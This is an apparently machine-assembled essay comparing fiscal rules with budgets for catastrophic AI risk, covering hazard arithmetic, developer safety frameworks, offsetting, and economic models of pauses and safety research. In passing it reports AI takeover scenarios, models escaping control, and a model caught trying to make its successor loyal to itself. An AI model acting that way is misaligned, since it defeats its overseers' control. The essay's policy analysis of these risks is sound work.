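# Where the fiscal rule analogy breaks down for catastrophic AI risk budgets

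## Fiscal rules, AI risk budgets and how they compare

A catastrophic AI risk budget, or risk budget for short, is a cap on the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe that developers may incur over a stated period. The term draws on public finance, where governments have tried for decades to limit themselves, usually through fiscal rules. A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. The deficit is how much more a government spends than it collects in a year, and the debt is what it still owes from past deficits.

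The European Union's treaties set reference values of 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) for a member state's deficit and 60 percent for its debt, according to the Council of the EU's *Economic governance framework*. Bulgaria's deficit rose from 3 percent of GDP in 2024 to 3.5 percent in 2025, as the Bulgarian broadcaster BNR reported in *EC sees grounds for excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026). In *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the press conference*, Dombrovskis attributed the 2025 excess to defence spending that an escape clause allowed, but said that such spending no longer explains the excess in 2026. The European Commission therefore plans to propose a formal procedure against Bulgaria. Everyone involved can look up the deficit figure and compare it with the 3 percent limit.

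Governments adopt fiscal rules to counter distorted incentives and the pressure to overspend, which is strongest in good times, according to Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Fiscal Rules Dataset*, the International Monetary Fund's catalogue of such rules. Lower taxes and higher spending are both popular, and their costs come later. The blog Conversable Economist adds that governments would rather not follow rules passed by their predecessors. At the end of 2024, 122 economies had fiscal rules, and average compliance was about 60 percent, according to Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) in *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*.

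An AI developer has an incentive problem similar to a government's, and arguably a worse one. The company and its investors get the revenue and the lead that come from moving fast, while the danger falls on everybody. The basic reason to look at fiscal rules is that, in both cases, the party that gains from exceeding the limit also decides how much to spend or how much risk to take.

### Where the idea of a risk budget comes from

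The philosopher Toby Ord used the phrase "risk budget" in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, meaning risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord worried that even a low, constant risk is fatal if it continues long enough. At 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which he considered a small fraction of what it could achieve. He concluded that humanity needs a "strict risk budget over our entire future", and he described risk as a non-renewable resource that each generation should use sparingly. Because Ord's budget covers every source of existential risk and has no end date, it is closer to a general principle for humanity than to a rule that a regulator could apply to a company.

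*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "budget" to individual developers. Each developer sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a described scenario with a probability attached, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The tolerance then works as a budget, because developers may "spend" risk up to it and divide it among capabilities. A company that wants to concentrate on coding, for instance, could allocate a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks that better coding makes possible.

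Developers cannot measure the probability of catastrophe directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into indicators that developers can measure. One set tracks danger, such as a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, and another tracks protection, such as how well the company secures the model against theft. If the danger indicator crosses its threshold, the protection indicator must reach a matching level, or development stops until it does. They also say that regulators should ideally set the tolerance, through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft.

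In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy scenarios about advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper describes four ways for the US government to slow AI development. The last, which is the group's best guess at the ideal regime, is an explicit numerical cap on catastrophic risk itself. Third-party risk assessors would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk the company will incur over a coming period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The example limit is less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

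The cap is attractive because, unlike cruder limits such as a ceiling on computing power for research, it would give a company more room if it became safer, for instance by switching to algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to trust. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the regime needs more preparation than the alternatives, depends on the judgment of assessors, and would be easier for a malicious government to abuse. The group worked out its proposals in about a week and offers its figures as an example. It would also adjust the limit as evidence came in, for instance by relaxing it if China accelerated, which is hard to reconcile with the fiscal idea of a lasting limit.

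### How monthly risks add up

One percent a month sounds modest. What it comes to over a year or two takes a short calculation.

The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole period. To get from one to the other, add up the hazards across the period and call the total H. In each very short slice of time the chance of coming through is 1 minus the hazard for that slice. Multiplying all those chances together gives e^(-H) for the whole period, where e is the constant 2.718. The cumulative risk is what remains:

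cumulative risk = 1 - e^(-H)

When the risks are given as monthly percentages, it is easier to multiply the monthly chances of survival. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for a year, there are 36 company-months, each with a 99 percent chance of passing safely, and the cumulative risk is 1 - 0.99^36, or about 30 percent. The formula with H gives the same answer, since a 1 percent monthly risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005, and 36 of these add up to an H of 0.36. Adding the percentages would give 36 percent, which is too high because a later month's risk matters only if the earlier months went well.

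Ord's point follows from the same formula. If the hazard stays at 1 percent per century, H grows without limit and the cumulative risk approaches certainty. If instead each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on), the hazards never total more than about 0.1, and humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

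The calculation needs one caution. Each 1 percent has to be the risk for that month given everything known by then, including the fact that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that assessors think it equally likely that the technology is harmless and that every company-month carries a 2 percent risk. Their average is 1 percent at the start, but over 36 company-months the cumulative risk is about 26 percent and not 30, because every quiet month is some evidence for the harmless case. Assessors who took that evidence into account would lower their monthly figures. Companies could then speed up until they were back at 1 percent, and the total would return to 30. (The sum also treats danger as something that builds up with time, although some of it may arrive with each jump in capability.)

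In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover during that period. The project assumes that the risk cap could lower this chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it calculates an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month. It adds that the monthly maximum would have to be higher than this average because the early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones.

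Over 18 months those numbers are roughly consistent, since three companies at 1 percent a month produce a cumulative risk of 1 - 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. But the regime is meant to slow things down. If the same passage took 30 months, the cumulative risk would be about 60 percent, and keeping it at 40 percent would require a monthly cap of a little under 0.6 percent per company. Adding a fourth company over the original 18 months would raise the total to about 52 percent.

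A monthly cap is not yet a full risk budget. It limits the rate at which companies take on risk, but it doesn't limit the total unless someone also fixes the number of companies and the number of months. In fiscal terms, it is a deficit rule without a debt rule. More than two-thirds of the countries that Acalin and colleagues cover have several rules at once, typically a limit on debt and an annual limit on spending or the budget balance.

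The level is also startling, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. A company at 1 percent a month runs a risk of roughly 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation figure, and the risk is of humanity's permanent disempowerment and possibly its extinction. The group defends the number by arguing that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve during very rapid progress. That may be right, but then 1 percent reflects what is feasible rather than what is acceptable.

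### What developers commit to now

Developers are a long way from any such budget. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Companies instead had capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do specified things. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities, and most did.

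The fullest check is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The highest score for defining a risk tolerance was Meta's 22 percent, followed by OpenAI's 16 and xAI's 13. Almost all the others scored below 10 percent.

These scores need careful interpretation because the assessors work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their criteria follow a framework by Campos and colleagues, also from SaferAI. A low mark partly means that a company has not adopted the assessors' preferred format. Several companies score higher on describing in words what they want to prevent.

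The central finding, though, does not depend on the marking scheme. None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and all of them left out the probability figure that a budget needs. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse, and has no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and expressly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

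Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its safeguards against what competitors already do. This is a serious gap for a budget because each company can truthfully report that it adds only a little to the danger the others have created, while no one limits the total.

Later work reports little progress. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list both setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept as unsolved problems. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (July 2026) still describe company thresholds as ad hoc and hard to compare, and note that Anthropic dropped its cyber category that February. They propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm, calculated for each route of attack as the number of attempts per year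 times the chance of success times the damage per success. They give illustrative numbers for cyberattacks, many of which are their own assumptions, but judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

The assessors that a cap would rely on have not produced quantitative risk estimates either. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a risk report based on access that companies gave it voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project points out that the report contains no such estimates. Anyone producing them would also have to deal with wide disagreement among experts.

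### The correspondence with public debt

A risk budget is therefore still a proposal, and fiscal rules can offer experience with making a numerical limit bind. The pairing in the table is a reconstruction for comparison, and neither Ord, Campos and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project proposed it.

| Public finance | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Deficit in a year | Risk incurred in a period |
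| Debt | Cumulative risk |
| Fiscal council | Risk assessor |
| Lender | |

The first two rows cover a flow and the total it builds up, although debts simply add together while risks combine by the formula above. A fiscal council is an independent public body that forecasts or checks a government's finances, and a risk assessor would do the equivalent for the danger a developer creates. The last cell is empty because AI risk has no counterpart to a lender, since the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are exposed whether or not they agreed to it.

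The usefulness of the fiscal precedent depends on three features of public debt. A government can repay what it has borrowed, so it can make up for a bad year later. It also usually survives exceeding its spending or debt limit. Bulgaria, for example, faces an EU excessive deficit procedure for a deficit of 3.5 percent of GDP. Finally, lenders who grow nervous can charge more or refuse to lend, which limits how much a government can borrow.

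## Debt can be repaid, but a risk taken cannot be taken back

### How a government works off an overshoot

Economists usually express public debt as a share of GDP. From one year to the next, the share follows a short equation:

debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + r) / (1 + g) - primary surplus

The interest rate on the debt is r and the growth rate of GDP is g, both including inflation. The primary surplus is government revenue minus spending other than interest, as a share of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, growth makes the debt smaller relative to GDP, and a primary surplus pays part of it off.

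Suppose a government's debt is at its limit of 60 percent of GDP, and a bad year raises it to 63 percent. If the interest rate on the debt equals the economy's growth rate, only the primary surplus, which excludes interest payments, changes the debt ratio. Six yearly primary surpluses of 0.5 percent of GDP then bring the ratio back to 60 percent.

Few governments pay off their debts so literally. They usually roll a bond over when it falls due, selling a new one to repay it, and let growth shrink the ratio of debt to GDP. At 2 percent interest and 3 percent growth, a government that owes 63 percent of GDP and runs no primary surplus gets back to 60 percent in five years. If the two rates were swapped, it would need a primary surplus of about 0.6 percent of GDP every year just to stay at 63 percent.

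Repayment can also be very hard. *Can Advanced Economies Avoid Debt Distress* (Darvas and Zettelmeyer, 2026) calculates the primary surpluses that would probably stabilise debt ratios over the next two decades. France needs a surplus of 1.3 percent of GDP, a level it has reached only six times in fifty years. The United States needs the same surplus and would have to improve on its 2024 budget by 5 percent of GDP to reach it. Surprise inflation can ease the burden for a while, but lasting inflation eventually pushes up interest rates. Still, some governments manage it. Greece ran a primary surplus of 4.0 percent of GDP in 2024, after adjustment for the business cycle, and Ireland, which also went through a debt crisis after 2008, owes only 39 percent of GDP.

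Cumulative risk depends on H, the sum of the hazards. Because a hazard cannot be negative, no year can reduce H the way a budget surplus reduces debt. At best, a developer can add nothing to H in a given year.

Economic growth also makes a debt easier to bear, because the debt becomes smaller relative to the economy, but it does not reduce a risk already taken. A 4 percent chance of catastrophe taken in 2027 will still have been a 4 percent chance in 2040, however rich the world has become.

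### Three meanings of paying back a risk

A developer that exceeds its risk budget and promises to make up for it could mean three things. *Offsetting* is taking less risk later, so that the total for the period stays as planned. *Refunding* is undoing past exposure. *Resetting* is treating the risk already taken as if survival had erased it.

A lender who is repaid with interest has lost nothing, but if people live through a year with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, later precautions cannot undo their exposure to that risk.

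Offsetting is possible within limits. Take a risk budget that allows 1 percent a year for ten years. The chance of coming through all ten is 0.99^10, or 0.904, so the cumulative risk is 9.6 percent. Now suppose the developer takes 4 percent in the first year. To keep the original total, the chance of coming through the other nine years must be 0.904 / 0.96, or 0.942, and the ninth root of that is 0.9934. Each of the nine years can therefore carry a risk of about 0.66 percent. The room shrinks quickly as the first year gets worse:

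| Risk taken in the first year | Yearly risk allowed in the other nine |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.66% |
| 7% | 0.31% |
| 9.6% | 0 |
| 12% | Impossible |

If the developer takes a 12 percent risk in the first year, the total stays at 12 percent even if it takes no risk in the next nine. A smaller overshoot can also be impossible to offset if it comes late. If the developer keeps to 1 percent for nine years and takes 4 percent in the tenth, the total is 12.3 percent and no years remain in which to offset the excess. A government that overspent in year ten could repay the debt in year eleven.

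Fiscal rules can also include offsetting. Switzerland, for example, keeps an account that carries deviations from its spending limit into later years. Control engineers have a more exact version of offsetting. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, consider an automatic controller that must keep a system within safe limits for an entire mission, with at least a set probability. The classic method limits the risk at each moment separately, much as a monthly cap does. Wang and Gros instead use the probability that the system will stay safe for the rest of the mission, which remains constant on average.

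The ten-year example shows what that average means. The developer starts out owing the public a 0.904 chance of safety. If it survives the year with a 4 percent risk, it owes a 0.942 chance over the remaining years. If it does not survive, the chance is zero. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by 96 and 4 percent, is still 0.904. A developer that resets its budget after surviving that year goes back to promising 0.904, and so takes more risk than the original total allows.

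Some later reductions in risk should not count as offsets. *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (Barry and Cullity, 2021) asks whether someone who imposes an excessive risk can make their conduct permissible by also removing an equal amount of risk, and answers "sometimes". Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* replies to Barry and Cullity and works through their cases, which concern a man who goes boating on a river.

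Suppose a man's boat releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. If he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units, the town is no worse off and the trip seems permissible. But if the townspeople had already paid him to extract 100 units, Barry, Cullity and Berkey all agree that the extraction no longer excuses the boating, because he owed it to them anyway. Similarly, a developer that has exceeded its risk budget cannot claim an offset for security measures or testing that it was already obliged to carry out. Returning to the limit of 1 percent a year doesn't count as an offset either, because the developer was already required to stay within it.

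Barry and Cullity disagree with Berkey about a third case, in which the man pays a neighbour to cancel an equally toxic boat trip and then takes his own. Barry and Cullity give him no credit for preventing someone else's pollution. Berkey agrees when no extractor exists, because then nobody may boat on the river and the man is using his neighbour's bad intentions to excuse himself. If an extractor is available at the same cost, Berkey thinks the town has much less to complain about. The AI equivalent would be a developer that asks for credit because its lead keeps a more reckless competitor out of first place. On Barry and Cullity's view, the developer would get no credit. On Berkey's view, it would help the developer's case if it could have run its project within the budget anyway, but a developer making this excuse usually cannot show that.

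The boater's extractor removes the toxin before anyone drinks it, but a developer that cuts its risk in the second year does so after people have already been exposed to the first year's risk.

### Should survivors ignore past overspending?

A finance minister cannot argue that last year's borrowing no longer matters, because the debt still exists and interest on it is due. A developer that has survived an overshoot can make this argument, and it is better than it first sounds:

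1. Nothing anyone does now can change the risk that the developer took last year.
2. A decision should depend only on what it can still change.
3. Given that no catastrophe happened, the danger ahead depends on future hazards and not on past ones.
4. So two developers with the same prospects should face the same limit, even if one took 4 percent last year and the other took 1 percent.

This is sunk-cost reasoning applied to risk. Holding the first developer to 0.66 percent a year delays whatever good its models would do. The same restriction would improve safety just as much if the regulator imposed it on the second developer, so it seems arbitrary to demand it from only one of them.

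The first premise is true. The second is reasonable for a single decision but much less so for a rule, because developers know the rule before they act. If overspending is always forgiven when no catastrophe follows, a developer never faces an effective penalty for it, because a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. A developer that took a 4 percent risk every year under such a rule would run a cumulative risk of 33.5 percent over the decade.

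The incentive reply shows that a developer must be penalized for an overshoot, but not that the penalty has to be a tighter risk limit. A large fine might deter just as well without delaying anything useful. It is also unclear whether a regulator would impose a damaging penalty once the danger had passed. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the policymaker still wants to follow it when the time comes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) finds that, in its model of a technology with uncertain harms, a speed limit that adapts to new information is the only time-consistent policy that is also robustly optimal.

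The third premise is unreliable because future hazards are only estimated, and an overshoot is evidence about how accurate the estimates are. Suppose an assessor thinks a company's risk plans are equally likely to be accurate or to understate its true risk by a factor of four. Suppose also that the chance of an overshoot in any year is one in ten if the plans are accurate and one in two if they are not. After an overshoot, the odds are five to one that the plans understate the risk. A plan for 1 percent then implies an expected risk of about 3.5 percent, and the company would have to plan for a little under 0.3 percent to bring the expected risk back to 1 percent.

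These numbers are invented, but they show that the evidence can justify a tighter limit than offsetting would. Surviving the year hardly weakens that evidence, since 96 out of 100 years with a 4% risk pass without a catastrophe, compared with 99 out of 100 years with a 1% risk. The argument is weaker if the company measured its risk well and exceeded the limit on purpose. The overshoot is then evidence about the company's willingness to obey limits, which a regulator would also want to know about.

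Another reply is that the budget was supposed to limit total risk. Ord's budget for humanity's entire future is the extreme case, since it would limit nothing if every century could reset it. A survivor can correctly answer that the total was calculated at the start, and that from today's position the 4 percent risk already survived no longer counts. But anyone who accepts this answer at every date is limiting only the yearly rate of risk.

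The reply about evidence is the strongest of the three. It concerns only future danger, which is what the survivor claims to care about, so it doesn't need to appeal to past commitments. It also means that two developers with different records rarely have the "same prospects" that the conclusion depends on.

### Withdrawn models and published weights

Developers sometimes seem to take a risk back, for instance by withdrawing a dangerous model. The effect depends on the kind of hazard.

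State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as an AI model of a given capability exists or is in use, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is danger that comes from advancing to a more capable model, whatever the speed, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of AI regulation on it.

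Withdrawing a model ends its state hazard, the risk that builds up for as long as the model is in use. The AI Futures Project recommends that if a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, it should take the model out of use until good safeguards are in place. Withdrawal prevents only future exposure. A release is therefore partly a risk already taken and partly a commitment to further risk, which the developer can still cancel.

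If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can no longer end the state hazard once others have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a model carries a state hazard of 0.1 percent a month and its developer withdraws it after a year, the cumulative risk from that source is about 1.2 percent. If people keep running published copies for ten years at the same hazard, the cumulative risk is about 11 percent. The hazard could fall as defences improve, or rise as people find new uses for the model.

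On the first anniversary of the release, a budget that counted only past exposure would show 1.2 percent in both cases. Assessors should instead count the whole expected future risk of published weights against the budget on the day of publication, because that is the last day the developer can choose not to release them.

Theft can have the same result without anyone deciding on it. The AI Futures Project points out that competitors may steal a model or distil it by training their own model on its outputs. It adds that such effects are hard to estimate in assessments focused on the near future.

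Step hazard cannot be undone once the step has been taken. If a training run had a 2 percent chance of producing a model that escaped control, and the model turned out to be manageable, that risk has passed. Deleting the model afterwards would end its state hazard, but would not undo the risk the company took by training it.

### What safety research can make up for

The most powerful way to offset a risk is to learn something that makes all later development safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts this into a formula for the hazard at any moment:

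hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(-S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which comes from research into aligning, understanding and testing models. An increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The knowledge lasts, so a month of research reduces the hazard in every month that follows. This looks a little like growth in the debt equation, but growth lightens debts that a government ran up long ago, whereas safety knowledge reduces only risk that a developer has not yet taken.

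In this model, slowing down gives research more time, but it also adds months of state hazard and does not change the step hazard of moving from one capability level to another. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts. State hazard continues at the frozen capability level, though Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that this hazard falls as knowledge grows.

#### The assumptions

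Gan's regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard. Under the development deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than a year late, so that a rival does not overtake. The AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capabilities research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

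The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of takeover, and a 40 percent chance under a risk cap. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start. That pause lowers the risk to 40 percent only if each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which Gan calls the fitted productivity of safety research.

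This argument rests on weak assumptions. Gan assumes that a risk cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard and that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. Gan also cites much lower probabilities of catastrophe, including a forecasting group's 25 percent for misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Using these lower probabilities does not change the main results on feasibility, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the full-speed risk, so a developer still has to reduce the hazard by the same factor.

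#### When a regulator can keep both promises

The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

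The company has 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and the permitted year of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation lets the company spend all 30 months on safety and leaves no time to develop the model.

To find out what would be enough, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, the company stops advancing and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development path exactly 12 months late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so it has quadrupled by then. The company can therefore repeat its old pace with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 and use the rest for safety.

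This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in Gan's fit. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the fitted full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the company goes back to spending 5 percent on safety after the first year, the required productivity rises to 108 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

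The approach also depends on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete as capabilities advance, learn-then-replay needs about 107 percent of the fitted productivity, even if all spare computing power goes to safety.

#### Why a late pause is a poor repair

A developer that has overspent might offer to pause as compensation. Gan's formula for the value of a short pause shows why the date matters so much:

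value of a month's pause = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead - hazard of standing still

At the start of development, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so pausing for a month to do ordinary safety research reduces H by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development goes on. From month 15.9, a pause increases the total risk because the company is holding a dangerous model while it learns things that protect only the little development that remains. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the same point about spending, that safety knowledge acquired early protects more of the development that follows.

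The difference is large for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research into safety, then resumes the original path. If the pause starts immediately, Gan calculates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the company waits until month 15.1, when it has already accumulated a quarter of the full-speed hazard, Gan's equations give an H of 0.347 before the pause, 0.256 during it and 0.112 afterwards. These sum to 0.715, or a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. The late pause is still better than no pause, but 29 percentage points of that risk came before it began, and no later safety research could have removed them.

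Gan also shows formally that a late pause cannot repair an earlier breach of the monthly ceiling. A pause meets both commitments only if the hazard never exceeded the ceiling beforehand, the current model stays below the ceiling during the pause, and the pause is long enough to protect the rest of development without exceeding the permitted year.

In one variant, the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, but half of early knowledge fades. Under a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the only 12-month pauses that pass begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the company has already broken the ceiling. The pause that would reduce total risk the most starts in month 9.2, which is too early to pass.

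The first of the three conditions is true almost by definition. Exceeding a monthly limit once breaks a promise never to exceed it, just as a single deficit above 3 percent breaks a government's promise never to run one. But a budget for total risk allows lower risk later to offset an overrun, as long as enough of the danger still lies ahead.

In Gan's scenario, a company that stayed exactly at the monthly ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research has only a quarter of the fitted productivity, while full-speed development still carries a 75 percent risk, Gan's version of the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 points, because the company moves so slowly to obey the monthly limit that it spends years exposed to state hazard. A cumulative budget would limit the probability directly, as Gan notes, but the company would still have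 to produce enough safety knowledge before the deadline.

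## When an overshoot is costly and when it is irreversible

A risk budget limits the chance of a catastrophe, but the harm from a breach depends on which catastrophe follows and how far its losses can be reversed. Some losses can be repaired at a cost, as when an owner rebuilds a burnt warehouse. Some are permanent for the people harmed, although society recovers, as it does after a fatal train crash. A few are permanent for society, because nobody survives to repair the damage or because the survivors no longer can.

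Exceeding a fiscal limit is usually just costly, whereas an AI catastrophe is final. To get back under its deficit limit, Bulgaria has to do little more than raise some taxes or cut some spending. But excessive debt occasionally ends in a crisis that does lasting harm, as it did in Greece.

### What the debt crisis cost Greece

Greece lost access to the bond markets in April 2010, a few months after revealing that its deficit was much larger than it had reported. European governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Greece €110 billion if it improved its budget by 11 percentage points of GDP within three years, as Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati recount in *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (2013). The emergency loans eventually came to €289 billion, according to *Moody's upgrade reflects Greek economy's progress* (Hürriyet Daily News).

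In *Greece and the Euro*, Alogoskoufis (2019) blames the budget programme imposed on Greece for the country's deepest and longest post-war depression. Real GDP per person fell by almost a quarter between 2007 and 2016. Unemployment quadrupled, peaking at 27.9 percent in July 2013.

In 2012 Greece also got rid of part of its debt without paying it, by exchanging about €200 billion of privately held bonds for new ones worth much less. Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate that creditors lost between 59 and 65 percent of the value of their holdings, and Greece gained relief worth about half of its GDP. Holders of 97 percent of this debt took part. Many had little choice, because Greece had changed its law so that the offer bound everyone holding bonds under Greek law once creditors with two-thirds of the principal approved. The government also made the offer more attractive by paying more than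 15 percent of the old bonds' value in safe short-term securities.

Risk has no equivalent of debt cancellation. A creditor can forgive a loan and bear the loss, but nobody can waive a chance of catastrophe on behalf of everyone exposed to it.

The Greek state has since recovered. Public debt fell from a peak of about 210 percent of GDP in 2020 to around 145 percent in 2025, according to the IMF's *Greece* (2026). In March 2025 the rating agency Moody's raised Greece to Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating, which means it considers default fairly unlikely. Cyprus Mail's *Moody's upgrade Greece to investment grade citing economic resilience* (2025) reports that Moody's credited public finances that had improved faster than expected. ABC News' *Greek government debt upgraded to investment grade* notes that other agencies had begun to restore the grade in late 2023. Moody's had cut Greece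 below investment grade in June 2010, so the full return took nearly 15 years.

Greece's public accounts recovered more completely than many Greeks did. After income falls by a quarter, it must grow by a third to return to its earlier level, which takes almost ten years at 3 percent a year. Even then, people do not get back the income they went without in the meantime. Hürriyet Daily News reports that skilled workers emigrated in large numbers. In its 2026 staff report on Greece, the IMF finds that households and firms have still not finished repairing their finances, and that low investment and weak productivity growth hold back the economy.

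### What a default does to people

Greece is one case, and it is rich by world standards. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart (2024), in *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default*, examine 221 cases between 1815 and 2020 in which governments defaulted on foreign private creditors, either by missing payments or by forcing worse terms on them. To estimate how each country would have fared without defaulting, they compare it with a weighted mix of countries that did not default but had closely resembled it beforehand. They leave out defaults that overlapped with armed conflict.

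On average, output per person returns to its pre-default level by the fourth year, but the comparison countries have kept growing. Defaulters are 8.5 percent behind them within three years and nearly 20 percent behind after ten. The gap is about twice as large for long defaults as for short ones.

The effects on health are harder to repair. After a default, infant mortality keeps falling, but more slowly than elsewhere. By the tenth year, defaulting countries have five more infant deaths per 1,000 live births than the comparison group, and life expectancy is 1.1 years lower. In a country with 500,000 live births a year, that gap in infant mortality means 2,500 additional deaths in that year alone. A later budget surplus can pay for better hospitals, but it can't reverse those deaths.

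It is uncertain how much of this the defaults themselves caused. The recession usually begins a year before the default, so whatever pushed the government into trouble may have caused some of the damage. Esteves, Kenny and Lennard report in *The Aftermath of Sovereign Debt Crises* that some economists find large and lasting losses, while others find brief losses or none.

The poverty estimates are especially unstable. *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default* (Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and colleagues, 2022) puts poverty about 30 percent above its pre-crisis level shortly after a default. The 2024 paper with the same title puts the number of poor households about 6 percent higher after five years and 10 percent higher after ten. According to that paper, household surveys are too infrequent to allow much confidence in the estimates.

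Most breaches of fiscal rules never come near a default, so these figures describe the worst that an overshoot can lead to. "Merely costly" understates that worst case because, although the state usually recovers, some of its citizens suffer irreversible losses.

A fiscal crisis can permanently damage a political community. The dominion of Newfoundland gave up self-government in 1934 because of its debts and never regained independence. But its people survived and could still decide what to do next, and in 1948 they voted to join Canada.

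### Where AI catastrophes fall on the same scale

Overshooting a carbon budget is an intermediate case because it is only partly reversible. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping global warming below a chosen level. If emissions exceed it, people can in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air later and bring the temperature back down, much as a government pays down excess debt. But they cannot bring back species that died out while the planet was too warm, and melted ice sheets would take centuries or longer to regrow.

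AI catastrophes range from mostly repairable to irreversible. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI systems to address catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, the laws define a catastrophe as an event in which an AI system materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Most of a billion dollars in damage can be repaired. Fifty deaths are permanent for the victims and their families, but California and New York would survive them, investigate and change their rules.

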